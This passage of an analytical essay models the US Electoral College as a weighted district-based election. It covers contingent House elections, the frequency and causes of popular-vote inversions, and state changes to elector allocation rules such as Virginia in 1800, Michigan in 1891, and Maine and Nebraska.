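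A more effective change is to use more information from each district than its winner. Chambers (2005), in *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, proves that for any two alternatives, a rule with the three properties either ignores the numbers of votes or gives a different outcome for every possible vote share. The second kind of rule needs infinitely many possible outcomes, which proportional representation has because its outcome is the composition of a governing body. In the 25-voter election, A's district vote shares of 60%, 60%, 60%, 0% and 0% average 36%, and every other map with equal-sized districts gives the same average.

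Chambers also shows that lotteries can come very close to majority rule. In one version, a district where A has 60% of the votes produces a lottery that gives A a 99.2% chance, and a district where A has 80% produces one that gives A 99.6%. The second stage can recover the exact vote shares from these small differences and average them. With nine votes out of 25, A would then have about a 0.7% chance of winning on every map with equal districts. Chambers concedes that it may be hard to find a representative willing to vote for a lottery. The method also works only for two alternatives. With three or more, only the proportional rule remains if each alternative's share may depend only on its own support.

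Legislatures have a whole number of seats, and voters may want a representative for their own district. *Representation in District-Based Elections* (Aybas, Celebi and Dutt, 2026) studies a family of two-party rules that balance local representation against statewide proportionality. At one end of the family, each district elects its local winner. At the other, each party gets the whole number of seats closest to its statewide share and takes the districts where it is strongest. This proportional rule is the only one in the family that is immune to gerrymandering. In 2016, Republicans won ten of North Carolina's 13 House seats with 53.3% of the vote, and the proportional rule would have given them seven.

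The proportional rule can give a district's seat to a party that most of its voters opposed. If A's nine votes are spread 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, the rule gives A two of the five seats, both in districts where most voters chose the other party. A party can also gain votes in every district and still lose a district it held, if it gains more elsewhere and that district is no longer among its strongest. Aybas and colleagues prove that only the local-winner rule avoids this. Intermediate rules are a partial remedy for gerrymandering, because the more weight a rule gives to statewide shares, the fewer maps produce a further gain of a given size for an already overrepresented party.

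None of these rules can divide a single office in proportion to the votes. If districts reported their vote totals instead of their winners, and the candidate with the highest sum won, the election would be a direct vote and the districts would not affect the result.

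## How the Electoral College fits the model

When Americans vote for president, they formally choose 538 electors, who meet in their state capitals in mid-December and elect the president. Electors pledge to support a candidate and almost always do. Florey (2017), in *Losing Bargain*, counts only seven electors who broke with their state's choice in 2016, although many prominent people had urged electors to do so. In practice, the election consists of 51 popular votes, one in each state and one in the District of Columbia, after which the electors won by each candidate are added up.

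### Fifty-one counts and a sum

A state has one elector for each of its members of the House of Representatives and two more for its senators. The District of Columbia has had three electors since the 23rd Amendment of 1961. Every ten years, after the census, each state gets one of the 435 House seats, and a formula divides the other 385 among the states by population. For the 2024 and 2028 elections, California has 54 electors, while six states and the District have three each, according to *How the Electoral College Works*, a chapter of *Every Vote Equal*, a book by advocates of a national popular vote.

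Let w(s) be the number of electors of state s, counting the District as a state. Let L(s, c) be 1 if candidate c gets more votes than anyone else in s, and 0 otherwise. If every state gives all its electors to its leading candidate, c's electoral votes are

EV(c) = w(1) × L(1, c) + w(2) × L(2, c) + … + w(51) × L(51, c),

and c becomes president if EV(c) is at least 270.

Forty-eight states and the District follow this winner-take-all rule. Maine and Nebraska give two electors to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. Maine has two districts, so its term in the sum is

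2 × L(Maine, c) + L(district 1, c) + L(district 2, c).

Nebraska has three districts, and in 2008 Barack Obama won one of the state's five electors by carrying one district. A ballot in Maine or Nebraska counts both in its district and statewide, so the country's 56 contests overlap. Only the 50 states and the District of Columbia form a partition of the voters in the strict sense.

A majority of all 538 electors is 270, but the Constitution requires only a majority of the electors whom the states have appointed. If California appointed none, 243 of the remaining 484 would be enough. New York appointed no electors in 1789 because the two houses of its legislature could not agree on a method, and the eleven Confederate states appointed none in 1864.

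If no candidate has a majority of electoral votes, the House chooses among the top three. *Why the Electoral College is good for political science (and public choice)* (Miller 2012) describes the procedure. Each state delegation has one vote, which a candidate gets only with the support of a majority of its members, and 26 votes elect a president. California's weight falls from 54 to 1 and Wyoming's from 3 to 1, while the District of Columbia has no vote. An evenly divided delegation in effect abstains, and the 50 delegations can also split 25–25. The House keeps voting until somebody wins. If it is still deadlocked on January 20, the new vice president, whom the Senate can choose if necessary, acts as president.

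### Compared with the runoff model

| | Runoff model | Electoral College |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Two | 51, two of them with districts inside |
| Who chooses the parts | The chair, for this election | Nobody, since state borders already exist |
| What a part contributes | The names of its surviving candidates | Between 3 and 54 electoral votes |
| Second stage | All voters choose among the survivors | An addition, then the House if nobody has a majority |
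| Ties | Eliminate or promote | State law within a state, the House for 269–269 |
| Information | The chair knows every ballot | Parties have polls and past results |

The most important of these differences is in the second stage. In the runoff model, a voter whose favourite lost in the first stage can still choose between the survivors. In the Electoral College, people vote only once, so a Republican in California has no further say once the state has gone to the Democrat.

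Ties also work differently in the Electoral College. The Constitution lets each state decide how to choose its electors, including what to do when the vote is inconclusive. New Hampshire once required electors to win an absolute majority of the state's votes, and its legislature filled any remaining places. The national count can also be tied when no state is, with two candidates at 269 electoral votes each. Both then go forward to the House, much as they would under ties-promote, but a different electorate votes in the final round.

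A party has much less information than the chair in the model, though it could once learn some results before the voting was over. A law of 1792 let the states choose their electors on any day within a 34-day period, so the result in one state could influence the vote in another. In 1845, Congress set a single day for the whole country.

The weights give voters in different states unequal roles, whereas every ballot counts the same in the final round of the runoff model. One way to measure this inequality is Banzhaf power, a voter's chance of deciding the election if everyone else voted by tossing a coin. Suppose one state has four times as many voters as another. The chance that a single vote decides a state is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of voters, so it is half as large in the bigger state. But if the bigger state also has four times as many electoral votes,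 it is about four times as likely to decide the national result, so each of its voters has about twice as much power.

The two extra electors for each state reduce this advantage but do not remove it. Miller calculated that a voter in California had almost three and a half times as much power as one in Montana, which then had three electors. He agrees with critics that real elections do not resemble coin tosses, but replies that the measure describes only the rules and leaves out facts such as which states are close in a particular year. The measure is therefore a poor guide to where a campaign should spend its money.

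### Two candidates and three

With two candidates, no split can change the winner in the runoff model, but a split can reverse the result of a district-based election such as the Electoral College. In the fifteen-voter election, A won two of the three districts with only six votes. Weighting the districts by number of voters would not help B, because they are all the same size. But if B's district had three electoral votes and the others had one each, B would win by three to two. The result of a weighted election therefore depends on which districts a candidate wins, as well as how many. With the weights for 2024 and 2028, a candidate who carries the twelve largest states wins with 281 electoral votes, even if an opponent carries the other 38 states and the District of Columbia.

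A third candidate who carries some states can keep both of the others below 270 electoral votes. In 1968, George Wallace made each of his electors promise to vote for him or for anyone he named. If neither Richard Nixon nor Hubert Humphrey had won a majority, Wallace could have offered one of them his electors in return for concessions. According to Miller, a deadlock became more likely during the campaign even as Wallace lost support, because the race between Nixon and Humphrey got closer.

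Wallace would have had to make his deal before the electors met in December. He had no party in the House, so he would have lost his bargaining power once the decision moved there. The Democrats controlled 26 delegations, exactly the number needed, but the result would have been hard to predict because some of their Southern members were sympathetic to Wallace and many probably preferred Nixon to Humphrey.

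### The closest formal model

At least three papers on control or gerrymandering mention the Electoral College by name. In their 2006 survey, Faliszewski and colleagues call it "deeply related, in fact, to partitioning of voters", but they mostly ignore it and treat presidential elections as large plurality elections to keep their examples simple. One exception is an example about discouraging people from voting, in which a broadcaster that favours Al Gore in 2000 announces that he has won Florida while polls are still open in the state's conservative Panhandle. Some voters there might then stay at home, which could cost George W. Bush all of the state's electors. This is control by deleting voters rather than partitioning them, because the division of voters into states stays the same.

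Lewenberg and colleagues and Dey both give the Electoral College as an example of a district-based election. Lewenberg and colleagues group it with parliamentary systems such as those of Britain and Canada, where voters choose representatives who then choose a government. Dey's other main example is India. Hemaspaandra and colleagues instead illustrate the runoff model with "subcommittees" that choose "nominees", terms that suggest a meeting more than a national election.

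A district-based election is the better match, but the usual version needs some changes. Lewenberg and colleagues describe such an election with a rule f that chooses a winner in each district and a rule g that combines the district winners into an overall result. In the Electoral College, f is plurality and g is a weighted sum with a threshold of 270 and the House as a fallback. In their own analysis, however, g counts every district once and may also require a minimum number of districts. Dey also counts districts equally. Under equal counting, a candidate who won only the twelve largest states would lose by 39 to 12.

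Some of these models assign weights to voters or, as in *Parameterized Complexity of Gerrymandering*, to the vertices of a graph. A state's electoral votes, however, do not depend on how many people vote there. If turnout in California fell by half, the state would still have 54 electors.

Voter weights are still useful for describing the second stage. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that a voter with weight 3 is indivisible, unlike three voters with one vote each. Under winner-take-all, California is like a single voter with weight 54. Miller also describes the top level of the system as a weighted vote among 51 states, but calls this picture, taken alone, "mostly a chimera" because the states' votes depend on how millions of people vote at the level below. In *Election Inversions and the U.S. Electoral College* (2010), Miller calls the whole system a "districted electoral system" whose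 districts have very unequal weights.

The remaining change is to fix the groups. In the model of Erdélyi and colleagues where neighbours must stay together, the chair still decides which groups go into which part. In the Electoral College, each state is both a group and a part, so the chair has nothing to assign. The Electoral College is therefore best described as a weighted district-based election with fixed groups.

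The hardness results concern the search for a winning split among a huge number of possible ones, but the Electoral College has only one split. If the ballots are known, anyone can find the winner by counting the votes in each state and adding up the electors. The difficulty of moving voters or borders, not NP-completeness, protects the Electoral College against a chair who wants to move voters between states.

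### Whether to call it control

The case against calling the Electoral College an instance of control is that it has no chair. No one drew state borders to elect a particular president, and no one designed the winner-take-all system as a whole. Florey writes that the system "evolved haphazardly at the state level", that the framers of the Constitution did not envision it, and that states adopted it to preserve their own influence. That motive doesn't favour one candidate over another, so it fits neither constructive nor destructive control.

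The formal question is only whether some split makes c win, so the answer is the same whether a chair chose the split or it came about by accident. In both cases, a losing candidate's voters have the same reason to complain if another grouping of the same ballots would have elected their favourite. Miller also describes deliberate attempts to help one side, with party politicians in the early republic regularly changing how their states chose electors.

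Both arguments are partly right, because "control" can mean an action or the possibility of one. The division into states is a partition that can affect who wins even if every official is impartial. It makes sense to reserve "control" for cases where someone changes that partition, or how a state awards its electors, to influence the result. By this standard, a candidate winning with fewer votes than the opponent is not evidence of control, since this can happen under a fixed partition that nobody has changed.

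### The House as a final round

The framers expected an election closer to the runoff model. Under the original Constitution, each elector voted for two candidates, at least one of whom had to come from another state. To win, a candidate needed votes from a majority of the electors, or just over a quarter of all the votes cast. If no candidate reached that threshold, the House would choose among the top five. Miller notes that delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention often spoke of the electors as "nominating" candidates, from whom Congress would elect a president. George Mason, a delegate, predicted that the House would make the choice nineteen times out of twenty.

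James Madison hoped to avoid this. He preferred a final round in which small states had as much power as large ones, because the large states would then have a reason to agree on a candidate beforehand. Voters in the runoff model never react to the second stage in this way. Miller considers Mason's forecast more realistic for the time, since electors in different states voted separately and could not communicate quickly. But national parties soon produced the coordination Madison wanted, and the House has chosen a president only twice.

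The House first chose a president under this system after the election of 1800. Thomas Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, each had 73 electoral votes, because electors could not specify which of their two votes was for president. In the House, eight state delegations supported Jefferson, six supported Burr, and two were evenly divided. Jefferson needed nine and did not get them until the 36th ballot. The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, gave electors separate votes for president and vice president and reduced the field for a House election from five candidates to three.

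That reduction mattered in 1824. The Federalist Party had collapsed, and all four candidates nominally belonged to the Democratic-Republican Party. To win, a candidate needed a majority of the electoral votes (131 of 261) or, if no one had one, a majority of the state delegations in the House (13 of 24).

| Candidate | Electoral votes | Delegations in the House |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Jackson | 99 | 7 |
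| John Quincy Adams | 84 | 13 |
| William Crawford | 41 | 4 |
| Henry Clay | 37 | Not eligible |

Miller thinks that Clay would probably have won if the House had been able to choose him. Clay was Speaker of the House and stood between Adams and Jackson politically, so he was probably the second choice of most of their supporters. No one recorded those second choices, but the argument is plausible. The election resembles the chair's trick of nominating a beatable opponent, because Adams was better off with Crawford in the House vote than with Clay.

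New York's vote shows how close the two outcomes were. The state split its 36 electors among all four candidates, with 26 for Adams and five for Crawford. If those five had voted for Adams instead, Crawford would have had 36 electoral votes and Clay would have been third with 37. Adams would then have entered the House with more electoral votes but probably lost the presidency.

Jackson also had the most popular votes, but Florey notes that writers generally leave 1824 out of lists of elections in which the popular-vote winner lost, because about a quarter of the states did not choose their electors by popular vote. Jackson led the count by states as well, but lost in the final round, where a small state's delegation counted as much as New York's.

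## How often the state count reverses the popular vote

Since 1828, when nearly every state let its voters choose the electors, four candidates have won an electoral majority with fewer popular votes than an opponent. Political scientists call this an inversion. *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College* (Miller 2011) analyses the first three, and *The 2016 and 2020 Presidential Elections in Historical and Theoretical Perspective* (Miller 2021) adds the fourth.

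| Year | Winner and loser | Electoral votes | Popular votes (millions) | Loser's share of the two-party vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | Hayes, Tilden | 185–184 | 4.03–4.29 | 51.5% |
| 1888 | Harrison, Cleveland | 233–168 | 5.44–5.53 | 50.4% |
| 2000 | Bush, Gore | 271–266 | 50.46–51.00 | 50.3% |
| 2016 | Trump, Clinton | 304–227 | 62.98–65.85 | 51.1% |

In 1876, an Electoral Commission voted along party lines to give all twenty disputed electoral votes to Hayes. Tilden needed only one of them to win, so this inversion resulted as much from the commission's decision as from the division into states. Some lists of inversions also include 1960, because Alabama's unusual ballot makes its popular vote hard to count, and one counting method, which Miller finds somewhat implausible, puts Nixon ahead of Kennedy nationally.

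Four inversions in 50 elections is a rate of 8%. All four occurred among the 14 elections with a popular-vote margin of about three points or less, so the rate in close races is 29%. All four also elected a Republican, but this is weaker evidence of a Republican advantage than it looks. An inversion could elect a Democrat only if a Republican won the popular vote, which, as Miller points out, happened only once between 1876 and 1888 and only once between 2000 and 2020.

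### Near misses

To see how close other elections came to a reversal, analysts rank the states by the winner's margin and find the one that takes the winner past 270 electoral votes. They then compare the margin in this deciding state with the national margin. David Baron has done this for most elections since 1900, using results from Wikipedia. In the table, D and R mark Democratic and Republican leads, in percentage points.

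| Year | National margin | Deciding state | Party the gap favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | D 3.12 | California, D 0.38 | Republicans, by 2.74 |
| 2000 | D 0.52 | Florida, R 0.01 | Republicans, by 0.53 |
| 2004 | R 2.46 | Ohio, R 2.11 | Democrats, by 0.35 |
| 2012 | D 3.86 | Colorado, D 5.37 | Democrats, by 1.51 |
| 2016 | D 2.10 | Wisconsin, R 0.77 | Republicans, by 2.87 |
| 2020 | D 4.45 | Wisconsin, D 0.63, and Pennsylvania, D 1.16 | Republicans, by 3.56 |
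| 2024 | R 1.48 | Pennsylvania, R 1.71 | Republicans, by 0.23 |

In 1916, Woodrow Wilson would have lost the presidency without California, despite leading the national popular vote by three points. In 2004, John Kerry would have won with Ohio, although George W. Bush led by about three million votes nationally.

The election of 2020 has two deciding states because a small shift could have produced a tie. Joe Biden won by about seven million votes and by 306 electoral votes to 232. If his margin had been 0.7 points lower in every state, he would have lost Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin, and the electoral vote would have been 269–269. The House, where Republicans controlled most state delegations, would then have chosen the president, even though Biden would still have led the popular vote by more than 3.7 points. According to Cook Political Report's *Lots of Data Points, Lots of Uncertainty*,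 the result was 126,000 votes in four states away from an inversion.

Brookings' *What the nation told us in 2024 state by state* gives a near-final count of 77.3 million votes for Donald Trump and 75.0 million for Kamala Harris. Trump won the Electoral College by 312 votes to 226. Political Wire's *Why Democrats Can't Learn Much From the 2024 Election* (2026) quotes the analyst G. Elliott Morris's calculation that Trump's leads in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin totaled only 230,000 votes. With slightly more than that many extra votes, divided among the three states to overcome each lead, Harris would have won by 270 to 268 while trailing by about two million votes nationally. She would have been the first Democrat to win the presidency while losing the popular vote.

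According to Baron's table, however, the gap in 2024 slightly favoured Republicans. One calculation assumes an equal gain for Harris in every state, which would have given her the national lead just before she won Pennsylvania. The other assumes a gain only in three battleground states, which would hardly have changed the national total.

*Decisive States and Margins* (2025), by National Popular Vote, a group that campaigns against the current system, applies the targeted calculation to the seven elections from 2000 to 2024. On average, about 280,000 votes in three states decided the presidency, while the national margin averaged 4.3 million. Such figures make the results look easier to change than they were, because nobody knows before an election which states will be closest.

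### Where the difference comes from

Three features of the Electoral College can make its result differ from the popular vote: the two extra electors for each state, the use of population instead of turnout to allot the other electors, and winner-take-all combined with where each side's voters live. The table uses Miller's figures for the 2000 election to show what each can contribute. It starts from the two-party popular vote and adds one feature at a time.

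| Method of counting | Bush | Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Winner-take-all, with states weighted by votes cast | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Winner-take-all, with states weighted by House seats | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Winner-take-all, with two electors added for each state | 50.4% | 49.6% |

Winner-take-all alone cost Bush 0.8 points, and the use of House seats instead of votes cast cost him another 0.5. The two extra electors per state then gave him 2.0 points and the presidency. Bush carried 30 states and Gore carried 20 and the District of Columbia, so removing two electors for each turns 271–267 into 211–225. (Gore has 267 here because the calculation ignores an elector who abstained.)

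The winner-take-all figure depends on Florida's close result, though. Florida cast 5.7% of the national vote, and Bush won it by 537 votes. If Gore had won Florida, Bush's share in the second row would have been 43.2%, and Gore would have become president with the two extra electors in place.

The same subtraction does not change the 2016 result. Trump also carried 30 states, and without the extra electors he would have won by 246 to 190 instead of 306 to 232 (the count before some electors broke their pledges). In 1876, Tilden would have won by 150 to 143, while in 1888 Harrison would still have beaten Cleveland. But in 1916 Wilson would have lost with 216 of 435 electoral votes, so the subtraction removes two historical inversions and creates one.

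Turnout matters because a state keeps its electors however few people vote. In 1916, Illinois had 29 electoral votes to New York's 45 but cast considerably more popular votes, because women could vote in Illinois. The effect was larger in the South before the civil rights era, where it helped Democrats win whole states with very few ballots. But Southern Democrats also won by enormous margins, which wasted many of their party's votes. In the 1940 pattern of state results, these wasted votes hurt Democrats more than low turnout helped them, and a Democrat needed about 51.5% of the two-party vote to win.

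Wasted votes also explain the 2016 inversion. Clinton won California by 4.3 million votes, more than her national lead, while Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a total of about 78,000, including 44,292 in Pennsylvania (Field 2025, *How Pres. Trump Won the 2024 Presidential Campaign*). Miller finds that the inversion would have happened even if each state's electoral votes had been exactly proportional to the number of votes cast there.

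The most extreme case is the election of 1860, though the reversal appears only when the votes against Abraham Lincoln are combined. Lincoln won 39.8% of the popular vote against three opponents. Miller calculates that if one candidate had received all the other votes, Lincoln would still have won by 169 electoral votes to 134, so his victory did not depend on a split opposition. Lincoln carried most of the free states with modest majorities and got almost nothing in the South. The weights of the states worked against him, because the Constitution counted three fifths of the slave population in allotting House seats.

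Inversions also happen when all districts have equal weight, as in the fifteen-voter election. In Britain in 1951, Labour won 48.8% of the votes and the Conservatives 48.0%, but the Conservatives won more seats. In *The Electoral College*, Strömberg (2024) likewise concludes that winner-take-all is the main cause of mismatches in the United States and that the overrepresentation of small states plays a relatively minor role. That overrepresentation can still decide a very close election, as it did in 2000.

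### The chance of an inversion

Miller estimates the risk by moving every state's vote by the same amount until the electoral result changes. This gives the range of popular-vote shares within which the leader would lose, called the inversion interval. In 1988 it was only 0.08 percentage points wide, so an inversion would have required almost a tie. In 2000 it barely included Gore's 50.27%. In 2016 it was 1.53 points wide, and a Democrat needed 51.53% to win. These are shares of the two-party vote, so the intervals are about twice as wide when measured by the margin between the candidates.

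The interval favoured Republicans in 14 of 16 elections from 1876 to the middle of the 20th century. From 1952 to 2012 it was usually smaller, and it favoured Democrats in 9 of 15 elections. It strongly favoured Republicans in 2016 and 2020.

Miller turns an interval into a probability by assuming that the popular vote follows a bell curve centred on 50%. For a narrow interval, the chance of an inversion is then roughly 0.4 times the interval's width divided by the standard deviation of the vote. For elections since 1828, the average width was 0.76 points and the standard deviation was 6.2 points, which gives a chance of about 5%. The elections from 1988 to 2008 had narrower intervals but closer results, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the chance was again about 5%. With that same 3.7-point standard deviation, the chance is about 16% for the 2016 interval and about 1% for the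 2024 interval, which was about 0.12 points wide.

Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2022) studied elections from 1836 to 2016 in *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*. They used past results to estimate how each state tends to vote and how much its vote varies, then used these estimates to simulate many elections. When the popular-vote margin is less than one point, which happens in about one election in eight, they estimate that the popular-vote winner loses the Electoral College about 40% of the time. This figure hardly changes between historical periods, even though the parties, the states and the groups allowed to vote were different.

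Miller's intervals suggest something similar. He estimates that the chance of a reversal is about one half when the popular vote is nearly tied, a quarter when the leader is one point ahead and an eighth at two points. Above four points, it is almost zero unless the country is as divided by region as it was in 1860. *Why the most popular candidate in a close election will probably lose* (White 2019) reports on the simulations, but its title overstates the risk, since a candidate with a 40% chance of losing will probably win.

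Cervas (2020), in *A Quantitative Assessment of the U.S. Electoral College, 1790-2020*, finds that inversions are likely when the national vote is close, but that the system itself has very little bias toward either party. For recent decades, however, the 2019 working version of the simulation study estimated a 65% chance that a Republican who narrowly lost the popular vote would win the presidency. This estimate reflects where each party's supporters live now, which can change within a few years.

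### Elections by coin toss

Theorists also call an inversion the referendum paradox. Some have asked how often it would happen if every voter chose by coin toss. In 2004, Feix, Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet simulated such elections and found inversions in about 20.5% of those with more than about twenty equal districts. Miller repeated the simulation with 120,000 elections and got 20.4%.

A short calculation explains the figure. With many voters, a candidate's lead in a district follows a bell curve centred on zero. The total vote adds up these leads, while the district count records only who is ahead in each district. The correlation between the two results is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Two quantities that follow bell curves centred on zero and have correlation r have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π, which here is 20.6%.

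With the states' actual weights, Miller found inversions in 21.9% of elections and ties in another 0.8%. Weights exactly proportional to the votes cast produced slightly more inversions. In a coin-toss election, a state with four times as many voters typically has a lead only twice as large, so four times the weight is too much. The two extra electors per state reduce the relative differences in weight and so bring the count a little closer to the popular vote.

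The model's inversion rate of a fifth applies when neither side has an advantage and the popular vote is practically tied. If 122 million people vote by coin toss, the typical margin is around 11,000 votes, far smaller than in any modern presidential election. The rate therefore doesn't imply that a fifth of real elections should be inversions.

### How far states move together

Estimates for real elections depend heavily on whether states deviate from the national trend independently or together. In his 2010 simulations, Miller let each state deviate independently, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Under that assumption, the average of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin will move more than two points toward a given party about 1% of the time, compared with about 9% if the three states always move together. All three voted for Trump in 2016, Biden in 2020 and Trump in 2024, so a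 model with independent deviations probably underestimates how often large gaps occur.

Moving every state by the same amount has a different weakness, which is that states shift by different amounts between elections. From 2020 to 2024, the national margin shifted 5.9 points toward Trump, but the margin in Pennsylvania shifted only 2.9. As a result, a gap of more than three and a half points almost disappeared in four years. An inversion interval is therefore a poor guide to the next election, even though it describes its own election well.

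Forecasters still expected a substantial Republican advantage in 2024. Outside the Beltway's *Electoral College Bias* quotes a forecast that gave Harris a 71% chance of winning more votes than Trump but only a 51% chance of winning the Electoral College. This implies at least a 20% chance that she would win the popular vote without winning the Electoral College. The gap in the actual result was small, which is evidence that the advantage of 2016 and 2020 was not permanent, though one election can't show that the forecast was wrong.

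### The smallest winning share

In a two-candidate race, a candidate can win 270 electors with the fewest votes by carrying some states by one vote each and getting no votes in the others. Finding this minimum means choosing states with at least 270 electors in total and as few voters as possible. This is a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable items that a bag can hold. Knapsack problems are NP-complete in general, but this one is easy because it has only 51 items with small weights. A computer can add the states one at a time and record the fewest voters needed for each number of electors up to 270.

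If the same proportion of residents votes everywhere, a candidate can win the Electoral College with as little as 21.6% of the national popular vote, compared with about a quarter for equal districts. This figure is based on 2020 census populations and the electoral votes for 2024 and 2028. The candidate would have to narrowly win the 39 smallest states and the District of Columbia while receiving no votes elsewhere. Together, these places have exactly 270 electoral votes and 43.1% of the population, the smallest share of any winning combination.

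Turnout differs between states. In Miller's calculation for recent elections, the states with the most electors per vote cast can together hold a majority of electors with about 45% of all votes, so a candidate who narrowly won each of them could win the election with about 22.5% of the national vote. But there is no fixed lower limit. If people in the 39 smallest states and the District of Columbia voted at half the rate of everyone else, 13.7% would be enough. A third candidate could lower the minimum further, since a candidate could then win a state with little more than a third of its votes.

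No real election has come near these figures, which require a candidate to win dozens of states narrowly and have no supporters in California or Texas. Lincoln's support in 1860 came closest to this pattern.

### If the candidates had campaigned for votes

Defenders of the Electoral College reply that the popular vote in past elections doesn't show who would have won a national count. Candidates campaign for electoral votes, so they neglect states they are sure to win or lose. Under a national count, they would campaign everywhere, and some people in safe states who now stay home would vote. Trump made this argument after the 2016 election.

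There is good evidence that campaigns affect turnout. Strömberg reports estimates that the 2012 campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the states they targeted most. In 2020, the candidates visited neither California nor New York. The Nation (2024) suggests that Harris, the Democrat, might have won the popular vote in 2024 if the focus on seven battleground states had not depressed turnout in those two states.

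The objection doesn't affect the historical count of inversions, which describes how the states divided the ballots people actually cast. But it limits what we can conclude from that count, because a national election would change the candidates' strategies and therefore some of the ballots, whereas a new split in the control model leaves the ballots unchanged.

If a national campaign had raised turnout by seven points in neglected states, and three quarters of eligible voters lived there, it would have added roughly ten million voters in 2000 and twelve million in 2016. The seven-point rise is a generous assumption, because the same campaign budget would have to cover many more people. Bush would have caught up with Gore in 2000 if the added voters had preferred him by 53% to 47%, while Trump would have needed about 62% of them to catch up with Clinton in 2016. So the objection casts real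 doubt on who would have won a national count in 2000. In 2016, higher turnout alone is unlikely to have been enough for Trump, and he would probably also have had to win over Clinton voters.

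## Who can change the split in presidential elections

State legislatures and Congress each hold part of the chair's power, although nobody can assign American voters to states. A state legislature decides how to choose the state's electors, so it can treat the state as one unit, divide it into districts or leave the voters out. Congress admits new states and sets the size of the House, which affects each state's share of the electors. Politicians have used most of these powers with the next election in mind.

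### Virginia's switch in 1800

Under the Constitution, each state appoints its electors "in such Manner as the Legislature thereof may direct". Every Vote Equal's *History of the Electoral College* lists twelve methods that states have used, including votes by district, votes by county and appointment by the legislature. Between 1789 and 1836, 21 of the 26 states changed their method at least once. Massachusetts switched before every election from 1792 to 1824.

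Virginia chose its electors by district in the first three presidential elections. In 1796, this helped John Adams defeat Thomas Jefferson by 71 electoral votes to 68. Adams's total included one elector from a Virginia district and one from a North Carolina district. If both states had used winner-take-all, Jefferson would have won by 70 to 69.

In January 1800, Jefferson wrote that "an election by districts would be best, if it could be general". But ten of the sixteen states gave all their electors to one side, and Jefferson thought it "worse than folly" for the other six not to do the same. If Virginia voted by district, Adams's supporters there could win some electors, while Jefferson's supporters in states like Connecticut won none. Virginia's legislature adopted winner-take-all, and Jefferson won all 21 of the state's votes, beating Adams by 73 to 65. Adams would have been re-elected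 if five of those 21 votes had gone to him instead. Jefferson was so popular in Virginia that Adams might not have won five districts, but Adams's party, the Federalists, had won eight of the state's 19 congressional districts the year before.

The Federalists made similar changes in Massachusetts and New Hampshire, which they controlled. For the 1800 election, both states moved the choice of electors from the voters to the legislature.

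Jefferson's argument applies to any party that controls a state and expects to win it. Winner-take-all gives the party more electors than districts would, whatever the other states do. When every state adopts winner-take-all, the gains largely cancel out, but a state that returns to districts on its own helps the other party. By 1836, every state used winner-take-all except South Carolina, where the legislature still chose the electors. The Senate approved a constitutional amendment for districts nationwide four times between 1813 and 1822, but the House never passed it.

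### Michigan's district law

A party can also gain by abolishing winner-take-all in a state it expects to lose. Michigan had voted Republican in every presidential election since 1856, but in 1890 Democrats won the governorship and both houses of the legislature. The next year, they passed a law that let each of the state's twelve congressional districts choose one elector. Two groups of six districts, one eastern and one western, would each choose one more.

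According to National Popular Vote's *Analysis of Seven Proposals for Presidential Election Reform*, President Benjamin Harrison, who had won in 1888 with fewer popular votes than his opponent, spent a tenth of his 1891 message to Congress attacking such laws. He warned that they would expose the presidency to gerrymandering. Michigan Republicans challenged the law in court, but the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *McPherson v. Blacker* (1892).

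In November 1892, Republicans won nine of Michigan's electors and Democrats won five. The five made no difference, because the Democrat Grover Cleveland beat Harrison easily. Republicans also won back the state government, and the first bill in the new state Senate repealed the district law.

The *McPherson* decision still gives legislatures a lot of freedom. They could even appoint the electors themselves, although none has done so since Colorado's in 1876. But federal law now requires states to appoint electors under laws they passed before election day, so a legislature can't wait for the results and then choose the method that suits it.

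### Maine and Nebraska

Maine has used the district method since 1972 and Nebraska since 1992. Donald Trump won one of Maine's four electors in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Democrats won one of Nebraska's five, in the district around Omaha, in 2008, 2020 and 2024.

Maine and Nebraska are the only states where congressional maps already affect presidential elections. After Barack Obama carried Nebraska's Omaha district in 2008, the state legislature replaced the district's Democratic-leaning suburb of Bellevue with suburbs that leaned more Republican. Obama lost the district in 2012.

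Omaha's elector could have decided the 2024 election, because Kamala Harris would have needed it to avoid a tie if she had also carried Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Trump and Nebraska's Republican governor therefore pressed the legislature to restore winner-take-all, but too few members supported the change. Democratic leaders in Maine had said that their state would respond by adopting winner-take-all too, in which case Trump would have lost an elector there.

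In April 2025, another bill to restore winner-take-all got 31 votes in Nebraska's 49-member legislature, two short of the 33 needed to end a filibuster. Passing such a bill became harder after the 2026 elections. Republicans will hold 30 seats when the new legislature meets, so they would need at least three votes from outside their party (Dunker, 2026, *With no supermajority, Nebraska lawmakers eager to find compromise on big challenges*).

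Republicans in other states have considered the opposite change. In 2011, the majority leader of Pennsylvania's Senate proposed the district method for the state, which Democrats had carried in five consecutive presidential elections. After Obama's re-election, Republicans discussed similar plans in Michigan, Wisconsin, Ohio, Virginia and Florida. Obama had won all 106 electoral votes of these five states and Pennsylvania. Mitt Romney carried 13 of Pennsylvania's 18 congressional districts despite losing the state by five points, so the district method would have left Obama with only seven of its 20 electors.

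None of the six states changed its law. One reason to hesitate is that campaigns have less to gain in a state that divides its electors. Some Pennsylvania Republicans in Congress also worried that Democratic presidential campaigns would spend money in their districts.

### Past elections counted by district

If every state had used the district method in 2012, Romney would have become president with about five million fewer popular votes than Obama. Obama carried 209 districts, 26 states and the District of Columbia, for 209 + 52 + 3 = 264 electoral votes. Romney carried 226 districts and 24 states, for 226 + 48 = 274.

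The table shows the same calculation for every election from 2000 to 2024, with Democrats listed first. The actual electoral votes are those before any electors broke their pledges.

| Year | Popular-vote winner | Districts carried | Electoral votes by district method | Actual electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Gore (D) | 207–228 | 250–288 | 267–271 |
| 2004 | Bush (R) | 180–255 | 221–317 | 252–286 |
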